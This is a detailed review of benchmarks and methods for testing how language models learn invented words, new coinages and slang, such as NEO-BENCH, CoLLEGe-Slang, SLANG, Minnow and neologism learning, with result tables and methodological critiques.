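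The test also has less variety than its size suggests, because the 200 questions for each pair of word classes all use the same two example sentences. If "She ___ at the group" makes the next sentence more probable for some reason unrelated to verbs, all 200 questions are affected. Using many example sentences for each word class would fix this.

### Blanks for words that people have coined

The new words in these tests are either invented or disguised real words. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) instead uses real new words, mostly coined between 2020 and 2023. It doesn't teach the model these words, so it measures what the model picked up in training. Each of the 750 questions is a short passage with the new word removed and six options: the new word, four wrong answers and a "distractor", a common word or phrase that also makes sense in the passage. One passage is about a website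 that no longer works as a source of news. The answer is *doomscrolling* and the distractor is *anti-productivity*.

| Model | New word | Distractor | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9% | 16.6% | 0.5% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 74.9% | 22.9% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 62.7% | 26.8% | 10.5% |
| BART Large | 18.7% | 14.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4 almost never chose any of the four wrong answers, so a strong model is effectively choosing between two options. Guessing between them would score about 50%, compared with 17% for guessing among all six. The distractor is also designed to be a reasonable answer, so a model may choose it because it hasn't learned the new word or because both answers fit.

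A model could also find the right answer by choosing whichever option looks newest. In the published example, *doomscrolling* is the only recent coinage among options like *surfing* and *lying*. If the other questions follow the same pattern, the models could have learned this shortcut from the five solved questions they saw first.

NEO-BENCH also shows that log probability alone is a poor way to compare a new word with familiar ones. For 422 of the passages, Zheng and colleagues filled the blank with the new word, the distractor and each of 5,000 common words, then ranked the results by the probability nine models assigned them. On average the new word came 463rd and the distractor 45th, even though the writer had used the new word. Yet LLaMA-2 7B, one of the nine, picked the new word in well over half of the multiple-choice questions. CoLLEGe-GRE avoids comparing new words with familiar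 ones by making all the options new.

### Where current models stand

Two Korean tests from autumn 2026 use newer models and better options. In KoAGE, the model chooses among four: the right word, another new word formed in the same way, a candidate that the researchers had rejected as not being a new word, and a near-synonym that clashes with the sentence. Kim and colleagues had a second model check that none of the wrong options fits the blank, and replaced any that did. Here are four of their 21 models:

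| Model | Words from before its training data ended | Later words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.1% | 63.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 100% must rest on few questions, since its training data runs to February 2026 and only 237 of the 4,271 words collected for KoAGE date from 2025 or 2026. Even so, the best models have almost no room to improve on this test. Defining was much harder, as in the averages given earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 19.5% of the later words from the word alone and 41.5% with a sentence of usage. A model choosing among options can rule out wrong ones and also take hints from the recognisable parts of many Korean coinages.

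Scores were much lower in *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) than in KoAGE, although both tests draw on the same yearly collections of Korean coinages. In KoNeoBench, the model chooses among five new words: the correct one, three picked at random, and a "hard negative", which has a related meaning or form and seems to suit the sentence but doesn't fit its exact sense. GPT-5.4 scored 66%, the best of nine models, whereas the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% in KoAGE on words from before its training data ended. Llama-3.1 8B scored 34% in KoNeoBench, where guessing gives 20%. Most of the wrong answers were the hard negative.

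Part of that difference may come from how the researchers ran the models. Lee and colleagues limited each answer to 16 tokens, too few to reason in writing, while Kim and colleagues ran reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting. But most of the difference probably comes from the wrong options. A wrong option that nearly fits can separate a model that knows the word's exact meaning from one that knows only its general area of meaning, but it can also make the question ambiguous. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on a sample of the questions, so people who know the language well can often find the intended answer.

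Neither Korean test teaches the word, so the scores don't show how well a current model would learn one from a few sentences. A harder version of CoLLEGe-GRE could test that by pairing *reticent* with a disguised *aloof*. Both words would suit Mary's behaviour at the reunion, so the sentence would need another clue, such as a mention that she had been glad to see everyone. The example sentences would also have to show that a reticent person can still be friendly.

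## Slang: testing with words that people have only just coined

Slang is another source of real new words, because people coin it faster than dictionaries record it. *Selfie* goes back to at least 2002, but OxfordDictionaries.com added it only in August 2013, as Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri note in *Emo, Love, and God* (2017). Its first entry on Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define a word, dates from 2009. Testers can find many words there that are already defined but that a model has probably read little about.

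Slang is also hard to guess from its form. KoAGE, a Korean test by Kim and colleagues, compares new words from different areas of life. Two-thirds of the institutional words are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning. Half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations, such as a word for a sudden awkward silence that keeps one syllable from each of three words. Given only the word, the proprietary models defined 37% of the institutional words but only 27% of the colloquial ones. Adding an example sentence raised the score by about 20 points for colloquial words and 13 for institutional ones. A model therefore relies more on example sentences to define slang, which makes slang useful for testing word learning.

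### CoLLEGe-Slang: one definition, four words

Teehan and colleagues built their third test, CoLLEGe-Slang, from slang and tweets:

1. They picked 80 recent slang terms by hand, with definitions and up to eight informative tweets for each, mostly from 2022 and 2023.
2. They sampled 120 more terms from Urban Dictionary and the Online Slang Dictionary, and found tweets for them in a Twitter archive.
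3. For each question they took one definition and four terms, namely the right one and three others.
4. The method under test learned each term from one to four of its tweets.
5. LLaMA-2 7B computed the log probability of the definition once for each term, and the term that made it most probable counted as the answer.

One term is *rizz*, which means skill at flirting. Its tweet mocks someone with so little rizz that even an AI girlfriend rejects them. Another is *gorpcore*, a fashion for hiking clothes, and its tweet is about a seller of vintage Gore-Tex hats. The model must pick which of the four sets of tweets matches a definition about approaching people in a flirty way.

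Guessing would score 25%. In the first two columns of results, LLaMA has only the embedding. In the last two, it also has the tweets in its prompt.

| Embedding of the new word | 1 tweet | 4 tweets | 1 tweet, also in prompt | 4 tweets, also in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (the prompting baseline) | – | – | 41.0% | 53.8% |
| Additive | 27.0% | 29.0% | 30.7% | 24.1% |
| HiCE | 34.0% | 32.8% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
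| Token tuning, one step | 32.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% | 24.1% |
| CoLLEGe | 49.3% | 60.0% | 56.5% | 69.8% |

CoLLEGe scored 60.0% without the tweets in its prompt, while the prompting baseline scored 53.8% with them. Teehan and colleagues suggest that the tweets may confuse the model more than a compact embedding does. This is unlikely, because adding the same four tweets to the prompt raised CoLLEGe's score by almost ten points (last row of the table). The baseline's random embedding probably lowered its score more than the tweets did, as it may have on the GRE questions.

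With 200 terms, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 3.5 points, so a lead of 6.2 points could be partly due to chance. The 16-point lead of CoLLEGe with tweets over prompting is too large for chance to explain. Oddly, token tuning with the tweets in the prompt scored no better than guessing, although a random embedding with the same tweets reached 53.8%. Teehan and colleagues attribute the similar failures of HiCE and the additive method to the difficulty of converting Word2Vec vectors for LLaMA, but token tuning involves no conversion.

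### Why the definition stays the same

If the test gave the model one slang term and four definitions, a wrong definition could score highest just because it was more probable to begin with. Suppose that a short, plain definition of *gorpcore* has a log probability of −30 and a longer one of *rizz* has −48. If learning *rizz* from the tweets raises its definition by 8, to −40, the definition of *gorpcore* is still more probable.

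CoLLEGe-Slang avoids this in the same way as WinoDict and Minnow's matching task, by scoring the same text for every option, here the definition *d* after each term *k*:

$$\log P(d \mid k) = \log P(d) + \log \frac{P(d \mid k)}{P(d)}$$

The first part is how probable the definition is without the term, so it is the same for all four terms. Only the second part, how much the term changes that probability, can affect the choice. In the example, the definition of *rizz* scores −40 after *rizz* and about −48 after the other three terms, so the model chooses correctly.

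The test could still favor the wrong term if that term's embedding makes every definition more probable, perhaps by making LLaMA more likely to produce dictionary-style English. To remove this bias, a tester could score every definition after every term and subtract each term's average score from its individual scores.

The test shows whether a model can recognise what a slang term means, but not whether it can use the term. To match *rizz* to its definition, the model only has to link flirting to a joke about a girlfriend rather than to hats. Since the other three terms are unrelated, the topic will often be enough to identify the answer. The model never has to write *rizz* in a sentence, so it could choose correctly even if it would write that someone "does rizz" instead of "has rizz".

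### Australian and Indian English: producing the phrase

A harder task is to hide the slang and have the model supply it. In *Far Out* (2026), Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi did this with 313 Australian and 64 Indian slang phrases. They took one set of examples from Urban Dictionary and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a second set, with four short scenes for each phrase. As in NEO-BENCH, the models had to rely on what they already knew. Some of the phrases are regional rather than new, such as *prepone*, the Indian opposite of *postpone*, which has been around since at least the 1950s.

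Dilsiz and colleagues tested seven fairly small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the hidden phrase exactly. They also measured how similar each answer was to the hidden phrase, using the cosine between the two phrases' vectors from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns short texts into vectors. The choice task, which they ran on only four of the seven models, offered the right phrase and three random ones from the same variety of English.

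| Task | Accuracy | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 2% | 0.27 |
| Free answer, told that it is Australian or Indian slang | 4% | 0.28 |
| Choice among four | 49% | 0.61 |

The 2% figure understates the models' ability. One sentence invites people to the beach on Sunday because there will be a ___ for the homeless, and *barbecue*, *concert* and *fundraiser* would all fit. Also, three of the models, including BERT, fill a blank with a single token, so they cannot produce a phrase like "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock".

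Dilsiz and colleagues point to the gap between accuracy and similarity in the free answers as a sign that models partly understand the slang. But the average similarity mixes right and wrong answers. A right answer has a similarity of 1, so if *a* is the accuracy and *s* the average similarity, the average for wrong answers is

$$w = \frac{s - a}{1 - a}$$

This gives (0.27 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.26, for the free answers and (0.61 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.24, for the choice task. So a model's own wrong answers were hardly more similar to the hidden phrase than the unrelated phrases it picked by mistake were.

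The two averages cover different sets of models, but the same calculation works for each model separately. For the Australian scenes that Gemini wrote, the largest set of questions, it gives:

| Model | Similarity of wrong free answers | Similarity of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.22 |

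Dilsiz and colleagues also computed similarity with a second model, which uses a very different scale but leads to the same result. For OLMo on these questions, it gives 0.74 for wrong free answers and 0.73 for wrong choices. The wrong choices aren't a perfect baseline, because a model presumably picks the distractor that fits best, so a random phrase might score lower. Even so, a similarity of 0.27 is weak evidence of partial understanding.

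The error analysis is more informative than the similarity scores. Native speakers sorted 120 of OLMo's free answers, taking the 30 least similar to the hidden phrase from each variety and each set of examples:

| Type of error | Hidden phrase | OLMo's answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal word | maggot bag (a meat pie) | pie | 13 |
| General word | absolute unit (a very large person) | behemoth | 22 |
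| Related but different meaning | bogan (an unsophisticated person) | heavy metal band | 20 |
| Misread situation | a kangaroo loose in the top paddock (not very bright) | more to this picture | 27 |
| Incoherent or unrelated | amber fluid (beer) | 34 | 38 |

Dilsiz and colleagues conclude that most errors are not complete failures and that "models understand the semantic content" but can't produce the regional expression. Of the 120 answers, 82 did have some connection to the context, but only the 35 in the first two groups kept the meaning. Complete failures were the largest group, and half of them came from the Australian examples on Urban Dictionary. The 120 were OLMo's least similar answers, so the proportions may be different among the rest.

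More importantly, OLMo never saw the words "maggot bag". Answering "pie" shows that it understood a sentence about food, but it may not have learned what "maggot bag" means. Similarity also measures meaning poorly here. "Pie" is an excellent translation of "maggot bag", but it was among the least similar answers, probably because Sentence-BERT hasn't learned the slang.

### SLANG: explaining a phrase from Urban Dictionary

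Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SLANG*, instead show the model the phrase in an example and ask what it means. They started with 7,220 Urban Dictionary entries from after January 2022, later than the training data of the GPT-4 version they tested. They dropped 5,463 because of users' votes, 1,328 for inappropriate content and 21 after checking whether GPT-4 already knew them, which left 408. They rewrote each definition in a fixed pattern covering what the phrase refers to, when people use it and what it suggests about them.

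They also made a second version of the test, in which each phrase keeps its form but gets a different meaning, with a new example by GPT-4 to match. Anything a model has read about the phrase is now misleading, so it has to rely on the example. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| How GPT-4 was prompted | Real meaning | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 47.2% | 21.0% |
| Reasoning step by step | 79.3% | 62.6% |
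| FOCUS | 88.2% | 84.9% |

FOCUS, Mei and colleagues' own method, combines the model's answers to three versions of a question. The first shows the phrase in its example, the second hides the phrase, and the third also changes other things in the example. Hiding the phrase should stop the model from interpreting it literally, which may be why FOCUS lost only about three points when the meanings changed, while the direct question lost 26.

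The percentages are the share of explanations that were similar enough to a reference, and no one marked them right or wrong. An explanation counts as accurate if its cosine similarity to the reference is above 0.7, using vectors from a model called SimCSE. GPT-4's average similarity was 0.65 with the direct question and 0.79 with step-by-step reasoning. Because these averages are on either side of the threshold, a moderate rise in similarity becomes a 32-point gain in accuracy.

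Some of that gain may only reflect longer answers. With the direct question, GPT-4's answers had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.19, which is typical of answers much shorter than the reference. A correct one-line explanation could score below 0.7 because it leaves out when people use the phrase. GPT-4 also wrote the examples for the changed meanings and may have made those meanings too obvious, as it often did for Teehan and colleagues before they told it not to.

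### SLANG-Q: current models and the effect of context

Mei and colleagues also released their unfiltered collection, which has more than 180,000 entries. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched it for 118 terms from LGBTQ communities. The resulting test, SLANG-Q, has 1,024 example sentences for 77 of the terms. The reference definitions come from other sources, mainly community glossaries and Wiktionary.

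Four models defined each term under four conditions. They saw it either alone or in a sentence, and the prompt addressed them either as a language expert or as an expert in queer internet slang. Denitto and Savoldi also checked 50 definitions by hand for each of two models in the two most different conditions:

| Model and score | Term alone | Term alone, slang expert | In a sentence | In a sentence, slang expert |
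|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct by hand | 70% | – | – | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout, BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout, correct by hand | 64% | – | – | 90% |

With context, the share of Claude's definitions judged correct by hand rose from 70% to 100%, but its BERTScore rose by only 0.01. The automatic scores greatly understated how much context matters. Without context, Claude explained *ace* as a great success rather than as someone on the asexual spectrum. Neither model could define *lesbotorium* when given only the word, but both worked it out from a sentence. The other five Llama definitions in the last column were partly correct. For example, Llama explained *bi panic* as alarm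 at a threat to one's bisexuality, when people use it light-heartedly for being flustered by attraction.

The hand check can't show how much of the improvement came from the sentence, because the condition with better results also labelled the term as queer slang. That label alone would rule out the everyday meaning of *ace*. It would probably help less with *lesbotorium*, whose form already suggests the topic.

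Denitto and Savoldi compare the models with a "human upper bound" of 0.48 on ROUGE-L and 0.91 on BERTScore. They set this bound without testing any people, by having GPT-5.5 write two shorter paraphrases of each reference definition and scoring the original against them. A paraphrase shares many words with its original, so a person who knew the slang perfectly and wrote a fresh definition would also score well below 0.48 on ROUGE-L. The hand check is a better ceiling. Claude reached it by getting all 50 definitions right, though with a sample that small its true error rate could still be about 6%.

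Many of these terms are old, however. *Friend of Dorothy*, meaning a gay man, dates back to the Second World War. So SLANG-Q mostly shows that current models have already learned established slang and can choose the right sense when given a hint, which is easier than learning a new word.

### Whose meaning counts

All of these tests need a correct definition, and with slang there may not be one. Nguyen and colleagues studied every Urban Dictionary entry up to July 2016 and found 1,204 definitions of *emo* alone. Some entries are opinions, such as one that defines *selfie* as the beginning of the end of intelligent civilisation. Others are jokes, such as one that defines *coffee* as "a person who is coughed upon". A model that explains *coffee* as a drink would fail a test built from that entry. The researchers also showed a sample of entries to paid raters, who didn't know most of the meanings.

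Votes are an imperfect filter. Nguyen and colleagues found that definitions with many votes in favour also tend to have many against, so the number of votes mostly reflects how many people saw the definition. Mei and colleagues had five volunteers check 200 entries, and the volunteers' decisions agreed with the vote filter about 97% of the time. This suggests that the entries are good, but a well-written entry may still define a word that nobody uses. Dilsiz and colleagues instead used one native speaker for each variety, and these speakers rejected 2,227 of 2,540 Australian phrases and 876 of 940 Indian ones. Because each variety had only one judge, we cannot tell how often a second would have disagreed.

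A definition can also be right in one community and wrong in another. When Denitto and Savoldi searched for their 118 terms, 58% of the 3,184 sentences they found used the word in some other sense, such as *bear* for the animal or *tea* for the drink. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a Reddit comment, a slang term and the definition from that forum's own glossary, then asking whether the comment uses the term in that sense. This would suit new words too, because it tests whether a model can tell the new meaning from an old one with the same spelling.

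Testers also remove a lot of slang for being offensive. After a vote filter left 1,757 entries, Mei and colleagues cut three-quarters of them as inappropriate. Denitto and Savoldi cut about a quarter of the sentences that had the right sense. Teehan and colleagues filtered their archive tweets for obscene words, while noting that online slang is often obscene. There are good reasons to leave this material out of a public dataset, but the scores then apply only to politer slang. They are a poor guide to how well a model would moderate a forum, where the removed words matter most.

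### How quickly the test goes out of date

*Slangvolution* (Keidar, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 slang words with 100 standard words in tweets from 2010 and 2020. The slang words changed less in meaning but more in frequency. *Duckface*, the pout that people made for photos in the early 2010s, still means the same thing, but people rarely use the word any more. So the definitions in a slang test may stay accurate for longer than one would expect. However, the study left out words with both slang and standard senses, such as *tool*, and these might change differently.

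The words themselves stop being new much sooner. *Rizz* was recent when Teehan and colleagues chose it, but it almost certainly appears many times in the training data of later models. Replacing it with a new token hides the spelling, but a model that has already learned the word might still identify it from context, such as a joke about failing to flirt.

One remedy is to keep collecting new slang, which Mei and colleagues designed their software to do for each new generation of models. The scores then come from different words each year, so a higher score could mean that the model is better or that the words were easier. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) instead puts fake slang terms into tweets about opioids and tests whether models can tell from the context that the tweets may be about the drugs. A tester can invent as many terms as needed and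 put them in the same tweets, which keeps the difficulty constant from one model to the next.

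## Writing with the word and acting on it

Language teachers often ask learners to use a new word in a sentence. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did the same with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using made-up words that they defined for it. They told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes."

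GPT-3 correctly treated *screeg* as a verb and put it in the past tense, though it added an extra *h*. It is harder to tell whether the model used the meaning, because "shouted" would fit the sentence better than "swung swords", and under the definition you screeg something rather than screeg *at* it. Brown and colleagues printed a handful of these sentences without scoring them. Later researchers have scored such sentences or tested whether a model follows an instruction containing the new word.

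### Minnow: writing one more sentence

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new sentences written by Llama-3 8B before and after Minnow training, much as they did with definitions. Each version of Llama read four example sentences and wrote a fifth. GPT-4o saw the same four, with "dax" in place of the new word, and picked the better fifth sentence or declared a tie. The words came from BabyLM, the ten-million-word collection used in the matching task, and from the 33 chimeras.

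| Version of Llama-3 8B | Decoding | BabyLM: unadapted wins | BabyLM: Minnow wins | Chimeras: unadapted wins | Chimeras: Minnow wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | greedy | 32% | 52% | 42% | 55% |
| Pretrained | sampled | 39% | 53% | 39% | 42% |
| Instruction-tuned | greedy | 41% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Instruction-tuned | sampled | 46% | 47% | 52% | 36% |

The chimera results are inconclusive because there are only 33 chimeras. The original instruction-tuned model beat its Minnow-trained version 17 to 12 (52% to 36%), but a gap at least that large would occur almost half the time if the two versions were equally good. The Minnow-trained version of the pretrained model beat the original 18 to 14, which is no more conclusive. On BabyLM, which has far more words, Minnow training clearly improved the pretrained model but helped the instruction-tuned model little.

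A sentence can win without using the word correctly, because both sentences can be wrong. For a blend of cello and bagpipe, the Minnow model wrote "The first movement is a ___, the second a minuet", as if the word meant a kind of dance. The unadapted model described a small, furry creature with a long tail.

GPT-4o also rewarded copying. An example sentence for a blend of trousers and shirt describes spilling pop on the garment in a cafe. The unadapted model repeated this sentence without its opening words, and GPT-4o preferred the result to the Minnow model's "The ___ is a bit tight." A copied sentence will use the word correctly whether or not the model has learned it, so it isn't evidence of learning. The Minnow model also copied when, after reading about a kettle that "bubbled and boiled", it wrote about a boy who looked into a pot and saw that it "bubbled and boiled away".

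A model can also use a new word correctly in a false statement. With *Hittites* as the hidden word, the Minnow model wrote that Hittite alchemists had popularised the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail. Wang and colleagues count this as an error, since the earliest known ouroboros is Egyptian. But the sentence correctly treats the Hittites as an ancient people and is wrong only about their history, so a judge who marks it down is partly testing general knowledge.

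### Catching the copies

In *One-Shot and Few-Shot Exemplification Modeling*, Harvill, Yoon and colleagues (2023) had already measured copying in a similar task. Their models wrote sentences for 167 meanings of ambiguous words such as *cool*, and the researchers scored the sentences for fluency, variety and match with the intended meaning.

One of Harvill and colleagues' methods takes a single example sentence, turns the target word into a BERT vector, and trains a second model to rebuild the sentence from that vector. The vector held so much information about the sentence that the second model learned to copy it. To prevent this, they replaced each vector with the nearest of 100,000 stored vectors, which keeps the word's general meaning and discards the rest. The correlation between the lengths of the input and output sentences then fell from 0.90 to 0.06.

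The copying version scored higher for meaning, 0.36 against 0.32, and sentences written by people scored 0.37. A tester who looked only at this score would have chosen the copying version, but its five sentences for each meaning were much more alike, with an overlap score of 0.77 against 0.51. For Minnow's test, rejecting any sentence that shares a long run of words with an example would be enough to catch copying.

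Harvill and colleagues also had the model define the target word from the new sentence it had written, and kept the sentences whose definitions came closest to the intended one. With new words, this would also filter out sentences that give little clue to the word's meaning, such as "There was a trunnick in the hall."

### Slang that models invent

People choose the word in these tests, but *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) lets the models invent it. The study compares 58,197 slang entries from GPT-4o and Llama-3 8B, each containing a term, a definition and an example, with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary.

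People often make slang by giving an old word a new meaning, and the dictionary has a fairly even mix of reused and coined words. When free to choose, GPT-4o almost always coined a word. (The paper reports 3 coinages in 1,000, but its argument only makes sense if these were the reuses.) GPT-4o's coinages had 2.6 meaningful parts on average, against 2.0 for people's. The dictionary's definitions were often about sex, money and insults, while GPT-4o's were about energy, laughter and surprise. Wu and Sun suspect that safety training steers the model away from offensive subjects.

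When the models did reuse a word, Wu and Sun measured the distance between its new meaning and the average of its dictionary meanings. The distance was somewhat greater for GPT-4o than for people, averaging 1.23 against 1.14. People's distances varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.21 against about 0.11, so human slang includes both small shifts in meaning and large ones.

Wu and Sun then trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples from each source. Neither source helped much when the model chose among four words or four definitions. When the model wrote definitions of slang, their average similarity to the dictionary definitions rose from 0.471 to 0.500 after training on human slang, and to between 0.486 and 0.494 after training on GPT-4o's slang.

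CoLLEGe-DefGen and part of SLANG use example sentences written by GPT-4. If models write about slang more cheerfully and uniformly than people do, a test built from model-written sentences may not show how well a model would learn a new word from real conversations.

### Following an instruction that contains the word

Someone who knows what *concise* means can obey "Give me a concise answer." Neologism learning, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, teaches and tests a new word in this way:

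1. They had a strong model answer a varied set of questions in a particular style, for example in a single sentence or with as much flattery as possible.
2. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap.
3. They trained the word's input embedding, and nothing else, until Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, preferred these answers to its usual ones.
4. They put the same instruction after 100 other questions. They counted words or sentences in the answers, or had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate them from 1 to 10.

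The training objective compares a wanted answer *y*₊ with a usual one *y*₋. For each, let *r* be the change in log probability since training began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_+ - r_-)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta\, r_+)$$

where *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The first term rewards an embedding that raises the wanted answer more than the usual one. The second rewards it for raising the wanted answer at all, which matters because the first term could also improve if both answers became less probable.

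The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training answers that the word closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training answers} - \text{usual score}}$$

Gemma usually averaged 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training answers averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma wrote about two sentences, which closes 98% of the gap. The table gives this score for all seven concepts and for two kinds of substitute, which are explained in the next part.

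| Concept | New word | Model's description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overusing "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

Changing a single vector achieved an average of 92%, which is impressive. The method also worked for subtler concepts, such as bringing islands into an answer. If asked how to get promoted, a model following that word might write about being surrounded by water with no way to reach "the promotion mainland".

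However, these concepts are easy to express in English. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with Mistral 7B and compared it with plain instructions. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers that suit schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% and the English instruction 85.7%. These experiments show that a new word can do about as much as a phrase the model already understands, but not whether it can teach the model something new.

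The words also worked less well when the instruction differed from the one used in training. Hewitt and colleagues tried other wordings for five of the words, such as "Answer in a ___ manner." The average over these and the original wording was 75%, compared with 101% for the original alone. Training with many different wordings raised that average to 96%, but someone who understands *concise* can follow "Be concise" without extra training.

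### Asking the model what its new word means

Gemma learned these words from examples and never saw their definitions. Hewitt and colleagues asked it to define them in English, and call its explanations self-verbalisation. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model's account of a new word may be plausible but made up. Plug-in evaluation tests the account by replacing the new word in the instruction with the model's synonym or description and measuring how much of the gap that closes. The longer descriptions came from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed into one instruction.

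On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, nearly as much as the words. This average includes scores above 100%, which aren't necessarily better, and counting each of those as 100% lowers it to 78%. The 127% for wrong answers came from an instruction to reply with a random word or "a random string of characters". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, rated the results as even more wrong than the training answers, but the training answers were factual mistakes, not gibberish. Plug-in evaluation scores only one quality, so a description can pass without matching what the word does.

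It is also unclear how much of each description came from Gemma's explanation of the word rather than the style of its replies. The questions end with "Give me a ___ answer", so the replies display the behaviour as well as describe it. Gemma's reply about the word for overusing "like" described focusing on individual elements and single thoughts, in sentences full of "like". Gemini's instruction included filler words such as "like", which Hewitt and colleagues suspect it picked up from the style of Gemma's reply. Even with that help, the description closed only 32% of the gap.

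The same thing may have happened with flattery, where the description scored 100%. In one reply Gemma wrongly called flattery responses "almost robotic" and overly formal, while in others it heavily complimented the questioner. Gemini's instruction was to begin with a warm compliment. To separate the effect of Gemma's descriptions from that of its behavior, a tester could give Gemini only ordinary answers written with the new word, with no questions about its meaning. If Gemini's summary of those worked just as well, the score would be weak evidence that Gemma can describe the word.

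### Odd synonyms and where they come from

Single-word synonyms, which involve no summariser, did much worse, averaging 25% for the first synonym and 39% for the best one. Some worked even though no person would have chosen them. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one of its answers was *lack*. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, the team first took this for a failure. Then they tried "Give me a lack answer", and Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

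Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, meaning one that seems unrelated to a human reader but has a similar effect on models. By their formula, *lack* closes 65% of the gap. Their other results give some idea of what an arbitrary noun would do in its place. *Record* had no effect, so not every noun shortens the answer. *Text* closed 60%, though it has no more to do with brevity than *lack* does. Trying a few hundred random nouns would show whether *lack* is unusual.

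Gemma began the list that contained *lack* by writing that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". It then gave synonyms for that meaning, including *no*, *absence* and *void*. The list could reflect a garbled sense of brevity, or Gemma may have made up the meaning and happened to list a useful word.

Many of the other synonyms can be explained more simply by the words the embeddings started from. Hewitt and colleagues started the embeddings of the new words for length from *accurate* and the other four from *single*. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were *exact*, *precise*, *accurate* and *identical*. Its synonyms for the word for overusing "like" were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated* and *single*. These are good synonyms for the starting words. Training had changed what the embedding made Gemma do, but the synonyms it gave still seemed to reflect the starting word.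 *Accurate* closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so the 36% for *exact* is weak evidence that Gemma had learned the new meaning.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, include the comparison needed to check this. They wanted to tie unwanted behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, to a token that users can't type. They started the token's embedding from that of *thing*, trained it, and asked each of three models 90 times for the token's meaning in one word. For comparison, they also asked about an untrained copy of *thing*.

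| Model | Most common answers for the trained word | Most common answer for the untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance, slight, risky, wrong | object |
| Gemma-4-31B | understand, lied, succeed | object |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity, object, thing | object |

Only Qwen's answers had anything to do with recklessness, and *risky* came up just 4 times in 90. OLMo still described *thing*. These models are several times larger than the one Hewitt and colleagues used, so size alone doesn't make self-verbalisation reliable. According to the blog post, nobody yet knows under what conditions it works.

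### Combining and negating new words

Words are useful largely because people can combine them. A model that has learned *trunnick* should be able to handle "two small trunnicks" and "that isn't a trunnick" without further training.

Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one each for short answers, answers that contain many numbers, and answers that are more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer. They compared using these words with giving five examples in the prompt. When a request names several concepts, the score is the harmonic mean of the success rates, which is low if any of them is low.

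| Requested | Examples in prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Probable | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and probable | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and probable | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The new words helped most with the concept that is hardest to convey by example. But the training data already contained requests for every combination, so the results don't show that the model can combine words without having seen them combined in training. The 0.48 score combines three separate success rates. Only 39% of those answers were short, so at most 39% could have met all three requests, and the true share may be much lower.

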